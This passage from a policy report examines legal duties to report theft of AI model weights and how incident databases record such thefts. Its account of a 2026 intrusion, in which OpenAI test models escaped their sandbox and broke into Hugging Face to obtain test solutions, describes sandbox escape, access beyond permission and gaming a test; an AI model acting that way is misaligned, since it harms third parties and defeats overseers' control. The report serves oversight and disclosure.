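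The five-day deadline is in Measure 9.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. It applies when a signatory's model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this exfiltration as "access or transfer" by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so an intruder who opened the weight files without copying them would count. This definition is wider than the one used elsewhere in this report because it includes unauthorised access, which is lower on the ladder of events. The deadline applies even if the signatory only has a reasonably likely suspicion that its model was involved in such a breach.

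There is serious doubt about whether this duty applies when nobody has misused the stolen model. Under the glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, and Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer's lawyers could argue that the theft alone has caused none of these. But the Code sets a deadline for weight exfiltration separate from those for deaths, infrastructure and property, which would make little sense if one of those harms also had to occur. The more natural reading is therefore that the theft alone must be reported. Recital 115 of the Act doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions model theft only as something providers must protect against. A provider that hasn't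 signed the Code has more room to argue that it needn't report a theft that has caused none of the listed harms.

NIS2 doesn't name AI developers, but its broad definition of cloud computing may cover a company that sells access to models over the internet. A 2024 Commission regulation requires cloud providers to report any incident that has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets. The weights of a closed model should qualify as a trade secret if the developer took reasonable steps to protect them. A developer covered by the rules would then have to report an incident in which the weights were copied, and might have to report one in which they were only accessed. Member states apply NIS2 through their own laws, so the developer also has to work out which country's law applies to it.

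Under the GDPR, the developer must determine whether the copied files contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If extraction is realistic, unauthorised access alone can be a notifiable breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Whether personal data was taken may be easier to establish if the employee also copied training data or customer conversations from the same folder. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring these notices only for high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours to submit them, so a company needs to check the current text.

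#### California and New York

Both state laws have an injury condition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". An analysis by the California State Assembly uses the same wording. Copying alone is therefore not reportable, however capable the model is. The same condition applies to access without copying, which would rarely injure anyone.

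The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone. If a developer learned that thieves were preparing an attack with its stolen model, it would have good reason to call the police that day, but SB 53 would not clearly require it to.

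If a model copied out its own weights, the incident might be reportable even if no one was injured, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour. This provision doesn't cover an employee's theft of the same files.

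New York lawmakers first chose a wider trigger. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the earlier version described in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, compromise or release of weights could count as an incident if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's injury condition instead. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million (previously $10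 million), and each later one up to $3 million (previously $30 million). The new office can still consider further reporting requirements by regulation, which could restore some of the earlier scope.

#### Federal rules

A listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident to the SEC on Form 8-K within four business days of determining that it is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the deadline as four days, without specifying business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must decide this without unreasonable delay. Copying weights can be material even if it injures no one. Access alone can be too, because the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised events that jeopardise the confidentiality of information on a company's systems. The US Attorney General can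 delay publication on grounds of national security or public safety. Private developers are exempt, but a listed company that invests in one or hosts its models may have to report if the theft is material to its own business.

The reporting duties in the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) depend on a final rule that CISA has not yet published. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). The version CISA proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026).

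National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists information technology among the 16 sectors and a substantial loss of confidentiality among the triggers for reporting, so a large AI developer would probably have to report the copying of a leading model even if no one has been injured. It is less certain that access alone would have to be reported, since the loss must be substantial. CISA may also have narrowed the rule since 2024. Developers that are cleared defence contractors must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq.

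### One theft, several deadlines

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a private American developer copies a complete model to a personal drive. The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, sells access to it in the EU and has signed the Code. Three weeks later, its security team matches the employee's file reads with a transfer of the right size. The company knows of no sale or use of the copy, and of no injury.

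| Day | Step | Is it due in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | The employee copies the files | Nothing is due, because the company doesn't know |
| 0 | The security team concludes that a complete copy left | The company is now aware, and the periods below start |
| 1 | NIS2 early warning | Yes, if NIS2 covers the developer as a cloud provider |
| 3 | NIS2 notification | Yes, on the same condition |
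| 3 | GDPR notice | Only if the files contain personal data and the breach puts people at risk |
| 3 | RAISE Act report | No, because there is no known injury (and the Act starts in January 2027) |
| 3 | CIRCIA report | No, because the rule is not in force; probably yes under the 2024 proposal |
| 5 | Initial report to the AI Office under the Code | Yes, on the more natural reading |
| 15 | SB 53 report | No, because there is no known injury |
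| About 33 | First update to the AI Office, and NIS2 final report | Yes, where the earlier report was due and the case is still open |
| 60 days after the case is resolved | Final report to the AI Office | Yes, if the initial report was due |
| No date | SEC Form 8-K | No, because the developer is private |

The day 5 deadline, which comes from a voluntary code, is the only one likely to bind this developer regardless of what its files contain or how NIS2 classifies it. The initial report to the AI Office should cover the dates of the incident, the chain of events, the model involved, any harm, what the developer has done, and what it recommends that officials do. It should also state what the developer doesn't yet know. California's reporting form, by contrast, has to cover only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A developer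 could complete that form without stating whether all the weights were copied.

Now suppose that on day 200 someone uses the stolen copy in an attack that injures people. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline would start only after the developer learned that the attack used its model. The developer can't see what anyone does with the copy, so it would probably find out only if police found the model on a seized machine. The two states would then learn of the theft more than six months after the developer did.

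### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a serious incident can fall outside the state laws even when a leading developer's own models cause it. Neither Hugging Face nor the developer has reported that anyone copied weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. A malicious dataset first exploited two faults in Hugging Face's data-processing software. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and was still assessing whether customers' data were affected. It didn't know which model had powered the agents.

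On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had run on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills in a test called ExploitGym. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

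Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine whether OpenAI had to report this incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in effect, so the question there is how its wording would apply. Three of the definition's four categories require injury, death or enormous damage. The other, deception by a model, applies only if several conditions are all met.

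The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and not, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, to provoke an attack on a real company. Showing materially increased catastrophic risk would be hardest, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws may not apply. They also object that a developer might need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to produce that information.

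The Code suggests a different answer, because Measure 9.3 covers cyberattacks as well as weight theft, and the reporting commitment applies throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI has signed the Code, so on the wide reading it had five days to report after learning that its models were involved. Any report would have been confidential, and the Commission's enforcement powers did not start until August.

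If the agents had copied customers' private models from Hugging Face, the US result would probably have been no better. SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report, and only for incidents involving their own frontier models. A hosting company that loses other people's weights therefore has no duty to tell the state unless it is also a frontier developer and one of its own frontier models is involved. This gap matters because a model's owner may be relying on someone else's logs and decision to disclose, as the October intrusions at hosting platforms showed.

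### Should the duty be wider?

Arnold and Llerena argue that mandatory reporting exists because developers know far more about their models' risks than governments do, and may be reluctant to share bad news. If developers report only mass injury or huge damage, officials learn little they would not have heard anyway. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed. More generally, they want reporting duties to depend on how likely the information is to change what officials or the public understand about risk, as reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures might. They would also cover unreleased models, and let agencies adjust the definitions by regulation and investigate when a first report leaves important questions open.

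Their case is especially strong for weight theft. With adequate logs, investigators can often tell whether someone copied a set of files, whereas deciding whether a model "deceived" its developer takes much interpretation. An early report can also let officials warn other developers about the route the thief used, or ask hosting companies to look for the copy, before anyone has used it to cause harm. A trigger based on what would change officials' understanding is harder to apply, because a company would have to guess what officials already know. A specific duty to report when someone accesses or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation would avoid that difficulty.

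Early reports are often wrong, though. Fireworks AI's changing notices are a recent example, and a company with 72 hours to report may have to do so while investigators are still collecting logs. Where full reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later. The Code already comes close to this, as it calls for updates at least every four weeks while a case remains open. The California and New York laws are weaker, because a developer that discovers more after its first report "may" file an amended one. It could report that the weights were accessed but not copied, find a copy a month later and leave the original report uncorrected. A wider reporting duty would need to make corrections compulsory.

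Disclosure may also help attackers, by revealing a weakness or by telling a thief that the company has noticed. This is mainly an argument against public disclosure, and only the SEC's duty, among those covered here, routinely leads to that. Even under that duty, a company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would impede its response. Confidential reports carry a different risk, since an agency that collects them becomes a target. In 2024 CISA told chemical companies that intruders had broken into one of its systems, which held their security assessments. An initial report can limit the damage from such a breach by naming the model, the dates and the type of route, and leaving out configurations and credentials.

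Confidentiality also makes it harder for others to learn from the incident. Arnold and Llerena want states to pass what they receive to federal agencies, and allied governments to exchange selected information. They point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The anonymised annual reports that California and New York plan will be of limited use for an event as rare as weight theft, because officials may have to remove the details that would make a single case informative.

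Companies also complain that reporting duties overlap. Many commenters on CIRCIA asked CISA for lighter duties, clearer definitions and closer alignment with other federal rules, according to MeriTalk. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposed rule would exempt companies that already report to another federal agency if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Both state laws also let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, though New York would require a copy of the report.

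The complaint that reporting duties overlap is fair for cyber incidents in general but weak for weight theft in the United States. The developer in the invented case might owe reports to three European authorities within five days, while the American laws in the table would require none. A new American duty would add some work for that developer but would not duplicate anything.

A more difficult problem is that wider reporting duties could discourage companies from looking for theft. Every deadline in the table depends on what the company knows, so a developer that keeps poor logs will have less to report. One that investigates carefully and discloses what it finds will attract more scrutiny than a competitor that doesn't look. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have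 a reason to do them badly or not at all. A duty to report weight theft should therefore come with a duty to log access to weights.

### Telling people without a legal duty

A developer can go to the police without first deciding whether any reporting law applies. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose model was responsible. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime in the US, and investigators can require outside service providers to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. The developer can't require this itself, and the provider's logs may be about to expire. In the employee case, speaking to the police before confronting the employee is sensible, because the employee might otherwise wipe the drive or pass it on. The developer gives up some control by involving the police, because prosecutors may later make the theft public.

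American companies can also report to CISA voluntarily. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, companies use the agency's form of 9 November 2026 to state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and a federal programme can protect their submissions from disclosure. In the invented theft, the company could report an insider case to a federal agency without waiting for the CIRCIA rule.

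Hosting providers and model-sharing sites are best placed to find a copy and take it down. They need file names, hashes and the dimensions of the weight matrices, none of which would let anyone reconstruct the model. Customers need to know whether anyone could have accessed their own customised weights, data or keys, which dates the logs cover and what they should do now. Their contracts may set a shorter deadline for telling them than any law does. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity before it had finished its own assessment, which was right because these precautions take little effort.

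Investigators should also avoid disclosing information by accident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. A developer whose weights have been stolen or leaked has even more reason to do this, since the hosted model it would otherwise use may belong to a competitor.

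Employees may know about a theft that their company has kept quiet. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In determining who is protected, the law defines these incidents more broadly than it does for the company's duty to report, and includes weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property. The employee must also reasonably believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers.

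An employee who disclosed the hypothetical theft could not accuse the company of failing to report it to the state, because no report was required. The employee might have a stronger case by alleging that a large developer had broken its own published safety framework, which must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. The provision protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the problem, but it does not mention journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates.

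New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, the Code says one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against staff who tell the authorities their concerns about systemic risk. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, gives firmer protection.

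Members of the public who find a leaked model can also report it. Code signatories have to tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents. California and New York must also let members of the public report a critical safety incident, which could be useful because outsiders have often discovered lost weights. But the person reporting is supposed to explain why the incident qualifies, and someone who has just found a torrent link is unlikely to know whether the model has injured anyone.

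## How databases record an incident

Regulators will keep most reports of weight theft confidential, so anyone who wants to count or compare losses has to rely on databases that other people compile, mostly from the news. The best-known ones together hold thousands of incidents, but none has a field for model weights, so an analyst has to search the text and read each result to count weight thefts.

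### From an event to a record

Every record starts with a source, such as a news story, a company's notice, a court filing or a private report from the victim. In *Position*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared collections of AI incidents and found that most relied on public material. Few took reports directly from the people involved, and only one, an academic set of 32 incidents, consisted of anonymous reports. If a company tells only a regulator about a theft, most of these collections will never include it.

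An inclusion rule then determines which events qualify. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, a separate taxonomy that Bieringer and colleagues first published in 2024, proposes that an "AI security incident" must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to one of several listed harms. These harms include breaches of intellectual property law, so the leak of a closed model would normally qualify even if nobody was hurt. California's reporting law would exclude the same leak because it requires an injury. Under the taxonomy's rule, an open storage bucket that nobody visited would not qualify, because it led to none of the listed harms. A database built on this rule would therefore contain almost no exposures, and nobody could use it to work out how often an exposure leads to a theft.

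Next, a coder reads the source and fills in the fields, and two coders may read it differently. Bieringer and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index:

J = tags that both coders chose ÷ tags that either coder chose

If one coder tags a leak "theft", "insider" and "confidentiality", and another uses those three plus "financial loss", they share three of four tags, so J is 0.75. Three co-authors coded five incidents and scored between 0.65 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, and also about whether an incident could affect other AI systems. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Five incidents is a small sample. The coders had also helped design the scheme, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

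Somebody has to correct the record when the facts change. A coder who recorded the Fireworks AI incident from the company's first bulletin would have had to change the entry a month later. Unless the database shows when each field last changed, a reader can't tell whether later evidence confirmed an old entry or nobody has checked it since.

### VERIS, field by field

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is the most widely used public scheme for coding security incidents of all kinds. The American telecoms company Verizon developed it and published it in 2010. A record has five sections, covering tracking details, the victim, what happened, how the victim discovered and handled the incident, and its impact. The section on what happened consists of the "four As": actor, action, asset and attribute.

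VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* gives a worked example in which an employee loses an unencrypted laptop holding personal data on 16 people. The actor is internal, an ordinary user. The action is an error of type "loss", caused by carelessness. The asset is a laptop. The attributes are availability, because the laptop is gone, and confidentiality, because somebody may read the data. The coder marks disclosure of the data as "Potentially" and the incident itself as "Confirmed".

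A weight theft fits the same structure, with some strain at each point.

**Actor.** VERIS classes actors as external, internal or partner, according to their relationship to the victim. All three have a field for motive, and external and internal actors also have one for type. A contractor who copies a model from the developer's servers would usually count as a partner, even if this report would call them an insider.

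VERIS sorts **actions** into seven families: malware, hacking, social engineering, misuse, physical action, error and environmental events. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password falls under hacking, and an employee who copies files against the rules falls under misuse. One incident can have several actions, but the notes to version 1.3.2 in VERIS's code repository list the ordering of these elements as a possible feature for version 2.0. Order matters when an intruder uses one theft to carry out the next, as at Cursor, where stolen session records led to credentials, which led to a malicious extension.

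The **asset** is the laptop, server, storage medium or person that the actor affected. If the weights were on a file server, the coder can record the file server as the asset, but the entry would look the same whatever the server held.

The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, a guide for the state's agencies, explains the three main attributes an incident can affect. Data lose confidentiality when an unauthorised actor observes or receives them, integrity when someone changes them without permission, and availability when they are missing or unusable. Copying model weights affects only their confidentiality.

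Within confidentiality, the coder chooses a type of data. The 1.3 versions of VERIS offer types such as credentials, medical records, source code and trade secrets, but not model weights. The closest type is trade secrets, which would group a stolen model with a stolen recipe. In the laptop example, the quantity field counts people's records, but a count would not be useful for a stolen model, which might be one file or a hundred depending on how the developer saved it.

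VERIS's treatment of disclosure causes a more serious problem. Its *Security Attributes* requires that someone actually observed or received the data for a loss of confidentiality, so exposure alone doesn't qualify. This makes sense for personal data, because a hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis does harm just by reading it. But nobody can memorise 70 billion numbers, so an intruder who opens a weight file and copies nothing gains very little. A coder could reasonably record both this incident and the theft of the whole model as confirmed disclosures, which merges two or three steps of the ladder of events.

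VERIS handles encryption better. It puts confidentiality and possession under one heading, though the security researcher Donn Parker distinguished between them. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key has ended the developer's sole possession of them but hasn't yet broken confidentiality. The coder can also record whether the data were stored encrypted, so a later reader can work out whether confidentiality was lost too.

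A developer could add its own fields for weights in the part of VERIS that allows local extensions, but other users would ignore them unless they had agreed on the same fields.

#### The databases built on VERIS

The VERIS Community Database applies the VERIS scheme to publicly disclosed incidents. Volunteers code incidents from news stories, breach notices and similar sources, and anyone can download the several thousand resulting records. The database is a reasonable place to look for comparable cases, such as thefts of source code, because readers can check the coding against the cited sources.

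Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on a much larger private collection. Cases come from Verizon's own investigators and from police forces, security companies and other contributors, and Verizon converts any that are not already in VERIS. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents, of which 12,195 were confirmed breaches, meaning that data reached an unauthorised party. The report publishes totals, charts and commentary, but not the underlying case files. If a contributor had reported the theft of a model, the case would be counted under trade secrets or internal data, and readers could not identify it.

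Analysts can also translate between VERIS and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs with industry partners, publishes a mapping between the two but warns that some VERIS entries have no exact equivalent. Translating a record can't add facts that the original coder never recorded, such as whether the intruder took all the files.

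### The databases built for AI

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers events in which an AI system was allegedly involved in harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. They then name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties harmed. Grouping reports by incident keeps multiple articles about one leak from being counted as separate leaks, and it lets editors attach a correction months later.

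The OECD's monitor mainly uses software to collect news stories, group those that seem to concern the same event, and classify them. It covers hazards, which could lead to harm, as well as incidents. This produces many entries quickly, but the wording of the press carries over into the data, as when the monitor labelled an accusation of distillation "systematic theft" of models. The OECD has also developed a common format for reporting AI incidents, which has 29 fields. Bieringer and colleagues point out that none of these fields concerns the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. The format therefore omits much of what a report of a theft should record.

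MITRE ATLAS comes closest to meeting the needs of a security team. It applies ATT&CK's approach to AI systems, and its public case studies break an attack into steps and label each step with a technique from the catalogue. MITRE's editors write or review the cases. Some describe real attacks and others describe researchers' exercises, so the number of case studies can't be used as a count of crimes. In October 2024, MITRE and a group of companies added a private channel, AI Incident Sharing, where organisations can submit incidents and members receive them in anonymised form.

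The sizes of the three AI collections in the table come from Bieringer and colleagues and are for June 2025. All three collections still accept new entries.

| Database | Who supplies the information | What outsiders can see | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIS Community Database | Volunteers, from public sources | Every coded record | Several thousand incidents |
| Verizon's breach report | Verizon, police, security companies and other contributors | Totals and commentary | 22,052 incidents in the 2025 edition |
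| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a published report; editors decide | Every incident, with its sources | More than 1,000 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news stories | Every entry, with its sources | More than 4,500 incidents and hazards |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE, researchers and companies | Every case study | 31 case studies |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations, in confidence | Very little | No public count |

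Adding these figures together would be a mistake because a well-reported incident may appear in four of the six databases, and the databases count different things. Some count breaches, while others count clusters of articles or researchers' demonstrations.

### One leak in three schemes

The leak of Mistral's "miqu" model is a good test because the basic facts aren't in dispute: a customer's employee passed on a lower-precision copy of an older model, and it ended up on a public site. The table is a worked example that applies each scheme's rules to those facts, and it doesn't reproduce existing entries.

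| | VERIS | AI Incident Database | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leak qualify? | Yes, as a confirmed incident | Arguably, as harm to Mistral's property | Arguably, since nobody broke in |
| Who did it? | Partner; motive unknown | Named only in the description; Mistral appears as developer | Named in the description |
| What did the person do? | Misuse, of the type "data mishandling" | Described in free text | "Full AI Model Access", then exfiltration |
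| What was lost? | Confidentiality of trade secrets; disclosure "Yes" | Mistral is the harmed party | "AI Intellectual Property Theft" |
| How did it come to light? | Through outsiders | Shown by the attached reports | Described in free text |

The AI Incident Database records what AI systems do to people, but in the first row somebody took the model itself. One editor could accept the leak because it harmed Mistral's property, and another could reject it because no AI system caused the harm. ATLAS also fits the case poorly, because it describes an adversary working step by step towards a target, and the customer's employee already had the files.

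How VERIS classifies the actor depends on which organisation files the record. In Mistral's record, the employee is best coded as a partner because they work for a business customer, although VERIS also lists "customer" as a type of external actor. If the customer filed its own record of the same leak, the employee would be internal. Both entries would be correct, but an analyst who merged the two files without noticing the overlap would count one leak as two, each with a different type of actor.

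All three schemes lose information that someone assessing the damage would want.

The AI Incident Database can list the system by name, while VERIS and ATLAS leave the name to the written summary. None of the three has a dedicated field for the version, the number of parameters or the base model. The leaked Mistral model was based on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, so the leak exposed only what Mistral's further training had added.

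The miqu files contained the whole model, with its values rounded. The VERIS disclosure field doesn't show whether a copy was complete, because the entry would be "Yes" even if only one file out of a hundred had leaked. Readers of the ATLAS entry would learn that the files got out, but would have to look in the text to find how much was leaked.

A stolen or leaked copy of the weights includes the model's refusal training but not the developer's filters. The schemes have no field for either safeguard, or for the watermark that Mistral's chief executive mentioned.

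The AI Incident Database comes closest to recording whether a stolen or leaked copy of the weights still circulates, because editors can add later reports to an incident, but this depends on somebody writing those reports. VERIS has dates for discovery and containment. "Containment" makes sense when a company blocks an intruder, but it is misleading for a file that thousands of people may have downloaded.

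An analyst who still wants to count weight losses in these databases should begin by searching for NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu. If a search misses these well-known cases, its failure to find others is weak evidence that no others occurred. The search terms should also include "checkpoint", "model files", "leaked model" and the names of file formats, since reporters don't always use the word "weights".

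### What researchers propose

Bieringer and colleagues drew up a new set of fields for their taxonomy after consulting practitioners. Their main structural change is to separate the vulnerability from the incident. One vulnerability can cause several incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. For example, a leaked key at a hosting company might expose the models of five customers. Five linked incident records that share one vulnerability describe this better than one large record or five unconnected ones.

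Several of their fields would improve a record of weight theft. One covers the model's supply chain, including whether its weights derive from an existing model and how they were adapted. Another records who had access to the model, the data and the queries. Others cover the security measures in place, whether the attacker got around them, and any evidence that someone acted on purpose. Half of the experts they consulted asked for the attacker's intent to be recorded. The attacker's identity is still missing and is left for future work.

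The form's field for describing the model needs changing before anyone uses it to report a theft. To make incidents reproducible, the field is meant to hold the most precise description available, which may include a link to the weights or the files themselves. This helps if the incident was a wrong answer from a public model, but for a stolen closed model it would put a second copy of the weights in the incident database. File hashes and the dimensions of the weight matrices identify the model without this risk.

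Practitioners who tried an early version called it bureaucratic and said it covered facts that a reporter might not know or might not want to share outside the company. Bieringer and colleagues accept that some users will need only some of the fields, and they haven't settled which should be compulsory. The choice matters a great deal for rare events, because if five of only ten records omit whether the copy was complete, analysts can compare just five on that point.

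ETSI, a European standards organisation, published two specifications for reporting AI incidents in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a global framework for describing incidents, and *Part 2* (2026) defines a common container for exchanging reports between organisations. The container would let a developer report one theft to several authorities without re-entering the details. It would help with counting thefts only if its fields distinguish access to the weights from copying them.

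#### When the actor is an AI agent

The form that Bieringer and colleagues designed doesn't cover AI agents. Its intent field records whether "an entity or a person" purposely caused the incident. A coder could stretch "entity" to include a model, but Bieringer and colleagues list agents among the subjects they have yet to address.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), written with input from 23 experts, covers attacks on AI agents. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, tamper with its memory or take over one of its tools. To help reconstruct such an attack, the paper proposes recording the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and wrote, the tools it could use and those it did use, and the identity under which it acted. The proposed form also records how much autonomy the designers allowed separately from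 how much the agent exercised at the time.

They suggest that their description of an agent could also be used for the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems. For weight theft, the most useful item in that description is the delegation chain, a record of who or what gave each instruction, back to the person or agent that started the task. If an agent sends weights to an outside server, the chain is the best evidence of who, if anyone, ordered the transfer.

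The older schemes are poor at recording intrusions in which no human chose the target. VERIS defines actors as entities that cause or contribute to an incident, which could include software, but its three actor categories describe only their relationship to the victim. A record of the July intrusion at Hugging Face would list OpenAI's agents as external, without showing that no human had chosen Hugging Face as a target. ATLAS would describe the agents' steps well, but their intent would have to be explained in the text. This is the one kind of case that suits the AI Incident Database best, because each entry names the AI system, its developer and its deployer without requiring a human culprit.

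A detailed record of an agent carries its own risks. The list that Pustozerova and colleagues give includes the tokens the agent used to log in. Investigators need to know which token was used, but a report that contains a working token leaks credentials. A compromised agent may also alter its own logs, so the developer should store them where the agent can't write. The EU AI Act requires operators of the systems it covers to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory and waits.

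### Sharing in confidence

Rare and sensitive events can be recorded in a database that only trusted parties can read, instead of a public one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run such a database since 1995. Its Incident and Trafficking Database covers nuclear and other radioactive material that is outside regulatory control, whether it was stolen, lost, sold or thrown away. More than 140 states take part voluntarily. Each appoints a contact who reports incidents on a standard form. When IAEA staff see press coverage of an incident that no state has reported, they can ask the state concerned to confirm it.

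Participating states see the details, and the public gets a short summary with totals. By the IAEA's count, states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts. About 55% of the thefts happened during transport.

A country with two thefts in thirty years can't learn much from its own cases about where material is most at risk. By pooling their cases, the states found that more than half of all thefts happened on the road or in transit, and each state can act on that without knowing who lost what. States probably also report thefts in confidence that they would never make public, since a theft of radioactive material is embarrassing and publicity may point other thieves to a weak site.

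Outsiders therefore can't see which states reported the thefts, check how a state classified an incident or tell whether a quiet year reflects better security or less reporting. Material spends far less time in lorries than in storage, so transport is probably much more dangerous per hour, but the summary doesn't give the number of shipments, and nobody can calculate a rate from the 55% alone. Some of the thieves who took material in transit may have wanted the vehicle and not known what was in it.

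Some of this applies to model weights, since developers also have few cases each, good reasons to stay silent and something to learn from one another. They might well find that most leaks happen while customers, cloud providers or contractors hold the weights, as with miqu and probably LLaMA. But two or three leaks are too few to establish this, and the transport figure for nuclear material is not evidence for it.

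Unlike radioactive material, model weights can be copied. The police can close the case of a missing radioactive source by finding it, but recovering one copy of a model doesn't rule out others, so a record of weight theft can never be closed in the same sense. The amount taken also means something different, because half a kilogram of material is half as much as a kilogram, but half of a model's files won't run. The IAEA's members are governments, whereas companies in an AI scheme would be asked to describe their failures to direct competitors.

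When incidents are rare, confidential reports can also reveal who was affected. If a scheme with six members announces one theft in a year, each of the five unaffected members knows that the victim is one of the others, and one more detail, such as the region, may identify it. The usual remedy is to publish a category only when it contains enough reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the rule can exploit it with carefully crafted reports. If the threshold is five, for example, a competitor could file four false reports in a category and, once the total appeared, know that someone else had filed a fifth. Organisers therefore need to verify who is reporting, even if they hide the names afterwards.

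Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories over narrative text, because readers can easily recognise an incident from a narrative, and give VERIS as an example of such a framework. They also cite biological weapons control, where fear of exposing intellectual property has contributed to under-reporting, and European aviation law, which combines compulsory reporting with the removal of identifying details and protection from punishment for people who report honest mistakes. However, aviation has a steady flow of small incidents to learn from, and theft of weights rarely results from an honest mistake. Protection from punishment would be more useful for exposures, such as when an engineer leaves a storage bucket open.

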